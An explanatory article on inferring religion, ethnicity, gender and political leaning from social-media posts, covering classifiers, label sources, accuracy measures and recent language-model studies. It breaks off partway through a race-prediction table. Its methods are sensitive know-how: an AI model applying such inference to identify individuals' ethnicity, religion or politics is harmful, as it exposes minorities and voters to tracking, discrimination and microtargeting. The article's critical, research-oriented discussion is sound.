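# Inferring religion, ethnicity and political leaning from social-media text

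## How a classifier guesses a personal trait from posts

Attribute inference means using data about someone to guess a personal trait they have not stated. On social media, the data are mostly text, such as posts, comments and profile descriptions. Computer scientists have written programs that guess a writer's gender, age, ethnicity, religion or party from such text. In *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies dating back to 2006 for age and gender, and to 2010 for race.

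Most of this research began with the problem of unrepresentative samples. A polling company knows the age and ethnicity of the people it telephones, so it can correct a sample that has too many of one group. Someone who counts opinions on Twitter (now X) knows neither. In *Using county demographics to infer attributes of Twitter users*, Mohammady and Culotta (2014) tried to infer the missing information so that researchers could make the same correction. But a program that estimates how many members of a minority are in a sample also produces a list of accounts it classifies as members. In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that a malicious actor could use such predictions to track or harass minorities, and their data agreement forbids anyone to analyse individual users.

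### Stating, inferring, identifying

A program might try to determine a harmless trait, such as whether an invented user, Robin, cycles to work. If Robin had posted "cycling to work in the rain again", the program would only have to find that sentence to read a stated trait. If Robin never mentioned a bicycle but complained about a headwind on the way to the office, a puncture that made for a late start, and the council turning a meadow into parking, most readers would guess that Robin cycles. That would be an inference, and it could be wrong because motor scooters also get punctures.

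Identifying the person behind an account, for instance by matching its style against texts whose author is known, is a different task from inferring a trait. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tests authorship verification and attribute inference separately. The two tasks overlap, however. In one experiment in *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), the researchers removed the true author from the list of candidates, so the program had to choose someone else. It tended to pick a person who shared the true author's demographic traits.

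Once someone has sorted accounts into demographic categories, advertisers and campaigns can treat a whole category unfairly without knowing anyone's name. Cesare and colleagues use the term "group privacy" for this problem.

In real data, the line between a stated trait and an inferred one is blurred. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained programs on comments by Reddit users who had given their gender, age, country or personality type. Forums about personal finance yielded some of the best predictions, partly because people there write things like "I'm a single male". Published accuracy figures therefore count some traits as inferred when users had stated them outright.

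### From posts to a probability

A classifier is a program that assigns each person or text to one of a fixed set of categories. To build one, researchers need a set of users whose categories they already have. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, did this in the usual way. They collected up to 3,200 recent tweets from each of about 4,000 people, about 5.4 million tweets in total. They ignored word order and represented each person as a list of 32,142 numbers, one for each word that at least 1% of the users had used. Each number was that word's share of everything the person had written. A measurable property like this is called a feature. They paired each list with a label, the category taken as the true answer, which in this study came from a survey.

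The remaining step is to find out how much each word should count, and a common tool for it is logistic regression. Every feature gets a weight, positive if it points towards the category and negative if it points away. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to a fixed starting value, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With three words, and weights invented for the purpose, a cyclist classifier might look like this:

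score = −1.2 + 0.9 × (headwind) + 1.4 × (puncture) − 0.6 × (parking)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The brackets contain the number of times each word occurs per thousand words. Robin uses "headwind" twice, "puncture" once and "parking" once, so the score is −1.2 + 1.8 + 1.4 − 0.6 = 1.4, which gives a probability of 0.80. Without the post about the puncture, the score would be 0 and the probability 0.50. A user who has written none of the three words has a score equal to the starting value, −1.2, and a probability of 0.23. If the researcher sets the cut-off at 0.5, the classifier labels Robin a cyclist from the full set of posts.

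To set the weights, the program can start with all of them at zero, so that every user scores 0.50, and compare these probabilities with the labels. It then shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction gives the correct labels a higher probability, and repeats this until further shifts bring no gain. If people labelled "cyclist" write "puncture" more often than others do, the weight for that word rises. Nobody gives the program facts about bicycles, so the same would happen with a word that has no sensible connection to cycling.

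With 32,142 words and only a few thousand people, some rare word will always happen to appear only in the cyclists' posts, and the program may wrongly treat it as a sign of cycling. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the program on people whose posts were not used to fit it. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar split their users into ten parts, fitted the weights on eight, used one to set the strength of the penalty and one for the test, then repeated the process with the parts rotated.

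### Why word counts carry the trait

People in the same group tend to share topics, ways of speaking, places and friends, all of which affect the words they post. A proxy is a word that correlates with a trait without being part of it. Among the American users in the study by Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, a cluster of cricket words correlated with the survey answer "Asian", probably because of users with family roots in the Indian subcontinent. Mohammady and Culotta found "texas" among the words most strongly associated with Latino users, and "sfo", the code for San Francisco's airport, among those associated with Asian users.

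Dialect is also an imperfect clue to a trait, and so is a style picked up from friends. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) studies African-American English on Twitter and warns that not all African Americans speak it and not all of its speakers are African American. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) describes a 16-year-old Dutch boy whose tweets were full of hearts and endearments. Of the 181 people who guessed his gender from the tweets, 77% thought he was a girl. His account showed that he talked mostly with girls, and he had probably picked up their style.

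A proxy can therefore be accurate for a group but useless for guessing one person's trait. San Francisco is 34.2% Asian, a high share for the United States, but nearly two thirds of the people who might mention its airport as their own are not Asian. Classifiers get around this by adding up thousands of weak hints, which works best for people whose posts contain many of them. Posts written in common words contain few, so the classifier falls back on guessing the largest group. Mohammady and Culotta found that the most common error was classifying a non-White user as White.

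### Where the labels come from

A classifier can only reproduce the pattern in its labels, so its guesses depend heavily on who supplied them. The labels usually come from one of four sources, each prone to different errors.

The best way to label a user's trait is to ask the user. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar paid people three dollars to give their Twitter name and answer a survey that included a question on race. They then asked whether the account was the respondent's own, and dropped 22 people who said it was not. Such self-reported labels are as accurate as the trait allows. But surveys cost money and so stay small, and they reach only people who are willing to link their answers to their account. Fixed categories also leave people out. The study excluded 153 respondents who chose "Multiracial" and 40 who chose "Other" because those groups were too small and too mixed.

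A less laborious way to label users is to search profiles for words such as "black" or "latina" and treat them as self-descriptions. Wood-Doughty and colleagues found 2.5 million Twitter users this way, but many were describing something else, as in "black sheep". Even after a first scoring step, only 76.7% of the matches in a hand-checked sample were real self-descriptions. Filters for other colours, plural nouns, stock phrases and quotations raised that to 86.8%. The quantity of labels can make up for the wrong matches. In tests on survey respondents, with the four groups balanced, adding the keyword labels to a smaller hand-labelled set nearly always improved the result.

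Selecting accounts by keywords in their profiles introduces a bias that is hard to correct for, since people who state their ethnicity in a profile may write differently from those who do not. It can also inflate accuracy. Mohammady and Culotta trained a classifier on accounts they had found by keyword, and it was right 77% of the time. Accuracy fell to 67% when they hid the profile descriptions, because part of the classifier's apparent skill had come from detecting their search terms.

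A third source is outside annotators, who judge the trait from a person's account and so provide a perceived label. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, tested such labels by showing annotators 20 tweets each from users whose gender was on record. Single guesses were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority of nine guesses 85.8%. The annotators relied on stereotypes that were mostly true but exaggerated them, for example by overestimating how much men post about sport and business. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels copied their tendency to mistake men for women. It was 83.4% accurate on new users, compared with 85.3% for one trained on the recorded genders.

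High agreement between annotators can be misleading when they set aside the unclear accounts. Two annotators working for Mohammady and Culotta gave the same race for 74 of the 76 accounts that both felt able to classify. In the main sample, the researchers discarded 230 of 1,000 accounts as unclear. The remaining accounts are easier to classify, so a classifier tested on them will look more accurate than it would on all users.

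The last method needs no information about any individual. Some tweets carry map coordinates, and the census publishes the ethnic make-up of every neighbourhood. Blodgett and colleagues matched 59 million tweets to census areas of 600 to 3,000 people and gave each user the average make-up of the places they had tweeted from. They call the result "a rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar list four problems: census figures go out of date, Twitter users differ from the population, users who share their location differ from other Twitter users, and people tweet away from home.

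Mohammady and Culotta fitted a classifier's weights to the 100 most populous US counties, without using any labelled users, and then applied the weights to individuals. It was nearly as accurate as a classifier trained on annotators' labels, at 81.7% against 82.2%. Both fell to about 55% on accounts the researchers had found by keyword. A classifier that works on one set of people may therefore do much worse on another, even on the same platform and in the same country.

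### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the cyclist classifier goes through 100 new users, of whom 20 really cycle to work.

| | Cycles | Does not cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess: cyclist | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Guess: not a cyclist | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, which here is 16 plus 72 out of 100, or 88%. But accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when most people belong to one group. A program that always answered "not a cyclist" would be right for 80 people out of 100 without finding a single cyclist. Likewise, 80.8% of users in the survey sample that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used for testing were White, so a rule that labeled everyone White was 80.8% accurate.

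The other measures separate the kinds of mistake:

- Precision is the share of people given a label who really belong to the group. Here it is 16 of 24, or 67%. It depends on how common the trait is and drops sharply for rare groups.
- Recall is the share of the group's members whom the classifier finds: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the group who are wrongly placed in it: 8 of 80, or 10%.
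- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), which gives 0.73. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either of the two is low. With several groups, researchers often work out F1 for each and take the plain average, so that a small group counts as much as a large one.

Which of these matters most depends on the use. A cyclist who misses an advertisement for bicycle lamps loses little. But if the category were a religion and a hostile government had the list, that government could harm everyone in the top row, both the eight people listed wrongly and the sixteen listed correctly.

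All four figures change with the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the classifier label fewer people as members of the group, usually with higher precision and lower recall. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a random member of the group gets a higher score than a random non-member. The 20 cyclists and 80 others make 1,600 pairs; if the cyclist has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.5.

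A classifier's score on any measure depends on the labels used to test it. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained a classifier on accounts that annotators had sorted by race. It separated African American users from the rest with an AUC of 0.946 on other accounts from the same annotated set, and 0.859 on people who had stated their race in the survey. Some of the gap comes from annotators misjudging users' race, and some, presumably, from the annotated accounts being easier to classify.

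### What the field had reached by 2017, and what language models changed

Cesare and colleagues gathered 91 studies that predicted the gender, age, race or ethnicity of social-media and blog users, 57 of them on Twitter. Gender was the easiest to predict, with an average accuracy of 0.83. For age, the average F1 was 0.91 with two age bands and 0.71 with four. Twenty studies predicted race or ethnicity, and eight of those reported no performance score. Methods that used only the text of posts averaged an accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.51. Methods that also used profile details or information about the user's contacts averaged 0.81 and 0.73.

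These are averages over a handful of studies with different categories and different kinds of label, so the second decimal place is not meaningful. The gap between 0.76 and 0.51 is more likely to be meaningful. It is consistent with classifiers that do well on the largest group and poorly on smaller ones, and the reviewers warn that accuracy is misleading in such cases. These results suggest that in 2017, text alone could give a researcher some idea of the ethnic mix of a group of users but was a poor basis for judging any one of them.

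Researchers still use the old pipeline. Agarwalla and Sayer replaced the word counts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a small language model that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They fed the embeddings of more than a million Reddit comments to logistic regression and another simple classifier. Compared with always guessing the most common group, this raised F1 by an average of about 0.25 for gender and 0.20 to 0.23 for the four personality scales. These averages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because a preliminary search had already dropped the less promising combinations of forum and trait.

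A large language model can guess a trait without labelled users or task-specific training, because its training text already contained the correlations between names, slang, subjects and groups. A researcher supplies only the posts and a question, though labels are still needed to check the answers. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the profiles of 263 American X users. Its guesses at race matched the annotators' labels 69% of the time from names alone and 80% with the profile description and three tweets added. The annotators had judged race mainly from selfies and left out unclear cases, so the figures share the weakness of all perceived labels. A language model is also harder to inspect than logistic regression, because it has no list of weights for individual words that could show a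 researcher that an airport code is standing in for ethnicity.

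## Political leaning: from Twitter classifiers to language models

Researchers reported much higher accuracy for political leaning than the 83% average for gender in the review by Cesare and colleagues. In 2011 Michael Conover and colleagues separated left-leaning from right-leaning Twitter users in the United States with 95% accuracy. In 2012 Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths distinguished supporters of the Democrats from supporters of the Republicans with 93% accuracy.

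Both teams needed users whose politics they already knew, and people who advertise their politics are the easiest to find. As Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Beyond Binary Labels*, Conover's team picked people who retweeted partisan hashtags, and Al Zamal's took users from public lists of party supporters. (A hashtag is a keyword marked with # that links a tweet to others on the same subject.) These people write about politics far more than most users do, and they write as supporters of one side.

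Derek Ruths, a co-author of the 93% result, came to doubt that it held for other Twitter users. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) admit that earlier papers, including Ruths's own, reported their accuracy without caveats, so readers could mistake it for accuracy on Twitter users in general. To measure the difference, they ran one method on three groups of users who differed in how openly they showed their politics.

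### Politicians, partisans and modest users

The first group consisted of 397 state governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives, whose party Cohen and Ruths took from official websites. The second consisted of 1,837 people who stated a political leaning in their profile. To find them, the researchers searched the profiles of US users for "Republican", "Democrat", "Conservative" and "Liberal", then read the matches and removed those like "Can't stand liberals!".

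Cohen and Ruths wanted their third group to be as close as possible to ordinary users. They call these users "politically modest", meaning that they mention politics now and then but do not declare a side, which also makes them hard to label. The researchers started with 10,000 American users whose profiles named no party. Paid annotators would have to judge each user's leaning from tweets, but they could not be expected to read a thousand tweets per person, so the researchers needed a few political tweets from each user.

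They counted the uses by Democrats (C_D) and by Republicans (C_R) of every hashtag that the politicians had used more than 50 times. They treated a hashtag as partisan if |C_D − C_R| was at least 75, and as neutral otherwise. A hashtag with 200 Democratic and 190 Republican uses would be neutral, and one with 150 and 20 would be partisan. They then took up to ten tweets containing a neutral hashtag from each user and dropped users who had no such tweets.

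Cohen and Ruths's choice of neutral hashtags matters a good deal. If they had searched for partisan ones, nearly every user in the group would have had a party's slogan in their tweets, and the classifier could have scored well by detecting it. Mohammady and Culotta had this problem with the accounts they collected by keyword.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then read the tweets of each of 1,500 users and labelled the user Republican, Democrat or unknown. Cohen and Ruths kept the users for whom at least three workers named the same party. That left 262 people according to the paper's table and 327 according to its text. Even the larger number is only about 3% of the original 10,000, so the modest users are those who talk about politics clearly enough for strangers to identify their party, and the experiment doesn't cover the rest.

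The researchers collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which represents each user as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The features were the words, phrases, hashtags and mentions most typical of each party, along with a few numbers such as how often someone retweeted. A quite different classifier, which modelled the topics people wrote about, gave almost the same results, so the choice of method probably did not matter much.

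| | Politicians | Declared partisans | Modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans / Democrats | 203 / 194 | 860 / 977 | 105 / 157 |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 91% | 84% | 68% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the larger party | 51% | 53% | 60% |

The last row, calculated from the counts in the first, makes the result for modest users look worse. With up to a thousand tweets per person, the classifier scored only eight points higher than a rule that labeled everyone a Democrat. Among politicians, the gain was forty points.

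Cohen and Ruths also obtained Conover's data, but only as word counts for 196 users. Their classifier was 87% accurate on it, between its scores for politicians and for declared partisans. This fits their suspicion that the 95% accuracy was due to the kind of people in the sample.

The text of the paper gives an accuracy of 65% for modest users, and of 11% for a classifier trained on politicians and tested on those users. The tables give 68% for the first and either 66% or 54% for the second. The tables are more reliable, because the 11% is hard to believe. With only two parties to choose from, a classifier that is wrong 89% of the time would be right 89% of the time if its answers were reversed.

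### Moving a classifier from one group to another

Politicians are easy to find and easy to label, so it would be convenient to train a classifier on them and then use it on everyone else. Cohen and Ruths tried every combination of training group and test group:

| | Politicians | Declared partisans | Modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Declared partisans | 62% | 84% | 69% |
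| Modest users | 54% | 57% | 68% |

Cohen and Ruths's table does not indicate whether the rows or the columns are the training groups. If the rows are, a classifier trained on politicians classified about 66% of modest users correctly. If the columns are, it classified about 54% correctly, fewer than if it had called them all Democrats. Either way, accuracy averages 63% in the six tests on a different group, against 81% in the three tests on the same group. Every figure in the table is above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, although Cohen and Ruths write that the transferred classifiers did worse than that. Still, the classifiers lost most of their advantage over guessing when tested on a different kind of user.

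The reason is that these groups use different words. The hashtag #obama ranked first among politicians, 147th among declared partisans and 568th among modest users. #obamacare, the nickname of President Obama's health-care law, ranked 5th, 128th and 4,113th. A classifier that has learned from senators how each party talks about health-care reform has little evidence for classifying people who hardly mention it.

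Cohen and Ruths measured the loss in three ways. First, they took the quarter of hashtags that best separated the parties in each group and counted the tweets that contained them. If neither party had favourite hashtags, these would appear in about a quarter of tweets. They appeared in 44% of tweets for politicians, 32% for declared partisans and 24% for modest users, so the modest users showed no collective preference. Second, they calculated the share of topics used by either Republicans or Democrats that both parties used. This overlap was 37% among politicians and 61% among modest users. Third, they compared the most informative features for each group. Politicians and modest users shared 9% of these features, while declared partisans and modest users shared 23%.

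Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues object that some of the fall might come from the labels instead. The Mechanical Turk workers who labeled the users saw at most ten tweets from each and had to guess, as the classifier did. Asking users for their own political leaning avoids this problem.

### A scale with a middle

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues recruited 3,938 American Twitter users for a paid survey, much like the one Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar used for race. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 (very conservative) to 7 (very liberal), with moderate at 4. The researchers removed 399 people who answered "apathetic" or "other", since these answers have no clear place on the scale. For each remaining person, they had a self-reported label and up to 3,200 tweets.

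A second set, built with the older method for comparison, held 13,651 users who followed four well-known politicians from one side and none of the four from the other. The liberal four included Bernie Sanders and Joe Biden, and the conservative four included Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio.

They then trained logistic regression models to separate matching pairs of groups, first the two ends of the scale and then pairs closer to the middle. The features were 500 clusters of words that occur in similar contexts and a hand-checked list of 234 political terms. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

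| Groups to separate | Political terms, as a share of all words | AUC, word clusters | AUC, political terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of conservative or liberal politicians | 2.6% and 3.0% | 0.891 | 0.972 |
| Very conservative or very liberal | 0.76% and 0.76% | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Conservative or liberal | 0.55% and 0.51% | 0.662 | 0.679 |
| Moderately conservative or moderately liberal | 0.42% and 0.46% | 0.581 | 0.590 |

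Classification accuracy falls with every step towards the political centre, and so does the amount of political talk. People who called themselves moderate used the fewest political terms, at 0.36% of their words. Followers of politicians used more than three times as many as the most extreme survey respondents. Even with users' own answers as labels, classifiers could tell moderate conservatives from moderate liberals only slightly better than chance, so the drop in accuracy that Cohen and Ruths had found among politically modest users was not an artefact of their annotators.

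In one transfer test, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues trained a classifier on moderate conservatives and moderate liberals, using the political terms. Its AUC was 0.590 on other people from those two groups and 0.891 on the followers of politicians. The classifier had learned well enough which words belong to which side, but the moderates seldom used them. A high score on outspoken users therefore mostly reflects how often those users use political terms.

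When words other than political terms predict political leaning, they do so as proxies. Very conservative users wrote more about religion ("god", "praying") and family, while very liberal users used more adverbs and comparisons and mentioned racism and feminism more often. A devout liberal could easily be misclassified. The researchers adjusted for age and gender when they looked for these words, because the very conservative users were older and more often men. They didn't adjust for either when predicting leaning, because they considered both useful signal. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from inferring users' age or gender.

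Placing people on the full seven-point scale was harder still. Always choosing the most common answer was right for 19.6% of users, and ordinary logistic regression was right for 22.2%. The best method trained seven classifiers together, one for each point, and shared information between related groups. It was right for 27.6% of users, and most of its errors were only one point off. In another test, the researchers left out the moderates and predicted the position of everyone else. The correlation between the predicted and stated positions was 0.37, so the tweets accounted for about 14% of the variation in people's answers.

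Easy test sets still remained common. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen earlier methods with accuracies between 66% and 97%. The 97% is actually an AUC from *Beyond Binary Labels*, which Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues had reported for followers of politicians as a warning about easy test sets. Pelrine and colleagues do acknowledge that tests on politicians are easy, and they point to a harder one by the political scientist Pablo Barberá. He used the accounts people followed instead of their words, and was right about 78% of some 42,000 users whose party registration was on record. For their own experiments, though, Pelrine and colleagues collected about 14,000 users by searching profiles for words like "republican" and "biden", much as Cohen and Ruths had found their declared partisans.

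The pattern extends beyond the two American parties. In *Generalizing Political Leaning Inference to Multi-Party Systems*, Fernandez de Landa, Zubiaga and Agerri (2023) tried to match users in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to one of four or five parties, using retweets rather than text. This worked well in all three places, but less well for users who followed only one or two of a party's politicians than for those who followed five or more.

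### Language models and talk about other things

A large language model might succeed where the classifiers of 2013 failed, if its training text has linked remarks about electric cars or a pop singer to how people vote. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two such models with no task-specific training: GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta that anyone can download.

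Their first set of users came from Debate.org, a website where two people argue for and against a proposition. It contained 3,511 users who gave their party in their profile (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats) and had written 22,265 arguments in total. The person who starts a debate assigns it one of 23 categories, such as politics, religion or music, so the researchers could separate political debates from the rest.

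The second set came from Reddit, which is divided into forums called subreddits. Because Reddit users do not state a party, Lee and colleagues looked in two partisan subreddits, r/Conservative and r/democrats, for people whose comments there had, on average, received more upvotes than downvotes. They drew 1,000 users from each and had 1,992 left after removing very short and very long comments. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each person, discarded those from the two partisan subreddits, and combined each person's comments within a subreddit into one text. GPT-4o then sorted the subreddits into the same 23 categories.

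For each text, the model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Scores are F1 averaged over the two parties, and guessing would score 0.5. On single texts, the models did only modestly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534.

The improvement came from combining the answers for one person, and from the confidence ratings. When GPT-4o gave the lowest rating, it did no better than chance, and when it gave the highest, its F1 was above 0.8. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of using this. Take an invented user who has written in five forums:

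| Forum | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Republican | 1 |
| Cooking | Republican | 2 |
| Films | Republican | 1 |
| Health | Democratic | 3 |
| Local news | Democratic | 4 |

A majority vote classifies this person as Republican, three to two. The second method weights each answer by its confidence. The Republican answers add up to 4 out of 11, or 0.36, which is less than half, so the result is Democratic. The third method takes a vote among only the answers with the highest confidence. Here only the text on local news remains, and the result is again Democratic. The third method did best in 10 of 12 comparisons.

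The method also discards most of what people write. On Reddit, the average user had written in about 21 non-political forums, and the method used the texts from an average of 2.4 of them. Most everyday talk reveals very little about a person's party, but one or two conversations can be enough to infer it.

| GPT-4o, whole users, highest-confidence texts (F1) | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |
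| Non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Non-political texts after a stricter filter | 0.670 | 0.722 |

The 0.799 for Reddit users is striking because their political comments were supposed to be excluded, but some of the forums left in were political. GPT-4o had classed r/MarchAgainstNazis as society, r/AskLibertarians as philosophy and r/climateskeptics as science. Lee and colleagues knew political remarks could slip through, so they trained a separate classifier to detect political texts and removed those it flagged. GPT-4o then scored 0.722 on the half of the users kept for this check. That is probably closer to how well it would do on ordinary conversation, though perhaps still a little high, because the filter was weak (F1 of 0.673 on Reddit). Llama scored 0.745 on the same filtered texts, which matters for misuse because a company can limit what its own service will answer but not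 what people do with a model they have downloaded.

Some topics reveal much more about political leaning than others. Religion was nearly as informative as politics on Debate.org, with an F1 of 0.742, followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sports, music, fashion and films were among the least informative. GPT-4o did better on topics whose wording resembled that of the political debates, and on topics that attracted many of the same people. The ranking of topics was similar on Reddit and for Llama, which suggests that it depends more on the subjects than on the website or the model.

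Lee and colleagues also averaged the model's confidence over all the texts that contained a given word. Confidence was low for "penny", "foods" and "car". It was high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also for "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Some of the high-confidence words are familiar proxies for party. Democrats wrote about Taylor Swift, or the electric-car maker Rivian, much more often than Republicans did. Other words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", were about equally common on both sides. Counting them would not separate Republicans from Democrats, but a language model can use what people say about the subject.

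### How much of the 2013 result still stands

Whether an F1 of 0.80 from non-political talk refutes Cohen and Ruths, as the 68% for modest users would suggest, depends on who the users were and what Lee and colleagues compared the models with.

GPT-4o's advantage over older methods is small when both combine a user's texts in the same way. Lee and colleagues trained several conventional classifiers on the same data and tested every model on a fifth of it at a time. On non-political Reddit texts, with a majority vote for each user, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.642 and the best conventional classifier had 0.619. GPT-4o reached 0.689 when only its highest-confidence answers were used. (This is below the earlier 0.799, presumably because each test had fewer comments per person.) The researchers used only a majority vote for the older classifiers because, they wrote, these do not produce confidence scores.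 But logistic regression produces a probability for every text, which could have been used as a confidence score. GPT-4o's main advantage is that it needed no labelled users, which makes the inference easier for people who could never have built a training set.

The choice of users is the more serious problem. The Reddit users had commented in r/Conservative or r/democrats, and other partisans had voted their comments up. They are much more like the declared partisans in Cohen and Ruths' 2013 study, whom the classifier labelled correctly 84% of the time, than like the politically modest users. The Debate.org users had filled in a party on their profile and liked to argue in public. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both groups are more willing than average to signal their politics, and that the results may not generalise. They did show that committed partisans reveal their leaning even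 in forums that have nothing to do with politics. Someone who argues in r/Conservative under one account therefore cannot count on hiding their leaning on another account by avoiding politics there.

Both sets had about as many Republicans as Democrats and no one who belonged to neither party, and the model could choose only between the two. Suppose that 1,000 users include 300 Republicans, 300 Democrats and 400 who support neither, and that the program labels 80% of the partisans correctly and splits the others evenly between the parties. It will label 500 people Republican: 240 Republicans, 60 Democrats and 200 who support neither. Its precision is 48%, compared with 80% in a test without the 400. The confidence ratings would help if the model gave low ones to people without a party, but the experiment could not show whether it does.

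The ratings also change who is at risk. Classifying a whole population requires a model that is right about quiet people too. But a campaign that wants to send different messages to likely supporters and opponents (political microtargeting, the danger that Lee and colleagues stress most) can skip everyone with a low score and still reach many thousands. The model's failure on modest users therefore does little to hinder microtargeting, and it protects only those users.

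Politicians have become even easier to classify. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, GPT-4 identified the party of US politicians from a single message on X with 93.4% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths had needed up to a thousand tweets per politician to reach 91%.

A fairer test of the 2013 finding would use ordinary people who had stated their politics in a survey. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*. They used a 2018 survey in which about 1,900 people, mostly from Britain, the United States and a few other Western countries, had given their Twitter names and answered questions about themselves. Of these accounts, 1,384 were still reachable. The researchers gave a language model only each person's username, let it look up the account on the web,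 and asked whether the person was liberal, moderate or conservative.

GPT-4o identified political leaning correctly 59% of the time, and o3, another OpenAI model, 42%. The models did worse on politics than on any other trait, and GPT-4o did significantly worse on conservatives than on liberals or moderates. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, but that is a low baseline. The survey had offered five answers and the researchers merged the middle three, so "somewhat liberal" and "somewhat conservative" people counted as moderate, and a rule that called everyone a moderate might also have done well. When the researchers supplied a link to the profile instead of the username, both models fell to 34%.

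These numbers agree with the 2013 and 2017 results, but they aren't conclusive. The models had to search for the posts themselves and may have found only some of them. They answered even when an account was suspended and only a name and a picture were visible. The survey answers were also about seven years old by then, and some people will have changed their minds. Three-way accuracy also can't be compared directly with two-way accuracy. A conclusive experiment would give a current model all the posts of people with fresh survey answers and accept "no clear leaning" as a reply. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Alizadeh and colleagues ran it. A newer model would probably infer more from the same posts than GPT-4o did, but no model can infer a leaning from posts that contain no sign of one, and the 2017 survey suggests that moderates' posts contain very few signs.

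### Counting a group instead of judging a person

Pollsters and political scientists mostly don't need to know how any one person votes. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, sampled accounts that had posted about the candidates before the 2020 presidential election and had a language model answer survey-style questions about each user, including how they would vote. The model's answers tended to agree with those of human raters. Cerina and Duch then estimated opinion within each demographic type and weighted the types by their share of the population. The weighting corrects for an unrepresentative sample but not for wrong guesses about the vote.

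A researcher who knows how often the classifier errs can correct those as well. Suppose a group is 60% Democratic and 40% Republican, and the classifier correctly labels 68% of each side. It also labels the other 32% of Republicans as Democrats, so it reports 0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 32 = 53.6% Democrats. The equal error rates have pulled the estimate towards 50%. Using the 68% figure, the researcher can recover the true share as (53.6 − 32) / (68 − 32) = 0.60.

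The correction works only if the classifier's 68% accuracy holds for the group being measured. If that figure comes from people who talk about politics more than this group does, and the classifier correctly classifies only 60% of each side here, it will report 52% Democrats. The same formula will then give 56%, when the true share is 60%. Cohen and Ruths found that accuracy in classifying individuals drops from one kind of user to another, and this drop also causes errors in estimates for the whole group.

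## Race and ethnicity: predicting census categories from tweets

Race and ethnicity are harder to ask about in a survey than party support, because the answer depends on the categories offered. American researchers usually use the US census categories, so predicting race from tweets means predicting which category the writer would choose on a form. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar chose the census groups partly because their respondents already knew them, and partly because the Census Bureau publishes figures on surnames in the same categories. They acknowledge that some scholars doubt whether race is a valid concept.

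Their survey sample had 3,937 people in four groups: 3,182 non-Hispanic White, 374 African American, 241 Latino and 140 Asian. White users were over-represented because one of the psychological studies attached to the survey accepted only White participants.

### Words and surnames

For each group, the researchers trained a classifier to separate its members from everyone else. They tried single words, then five other kinds of information: 73 word lists that psychologists compiled by hand, 1,000 word clusters, parts of speech, emotion scores, and surnames. The table gives AUCs.

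| Features | African American | Latino | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and income, without any text | 0.630 | 0.638 | 0.659 | 0.618 |
| Emotions | 0.621 | 0.617 | 0.578 | 0.609 |
| Parts of speech | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.686 |
| Hand-made word lists | 0.775 | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| Word clusters | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.731 | 0.758 |
| Single words | 0.866 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
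| All text features | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.797 |
| Surname alone | 0.681 | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.719 |
| All text features and surname | 0.884 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.825 |

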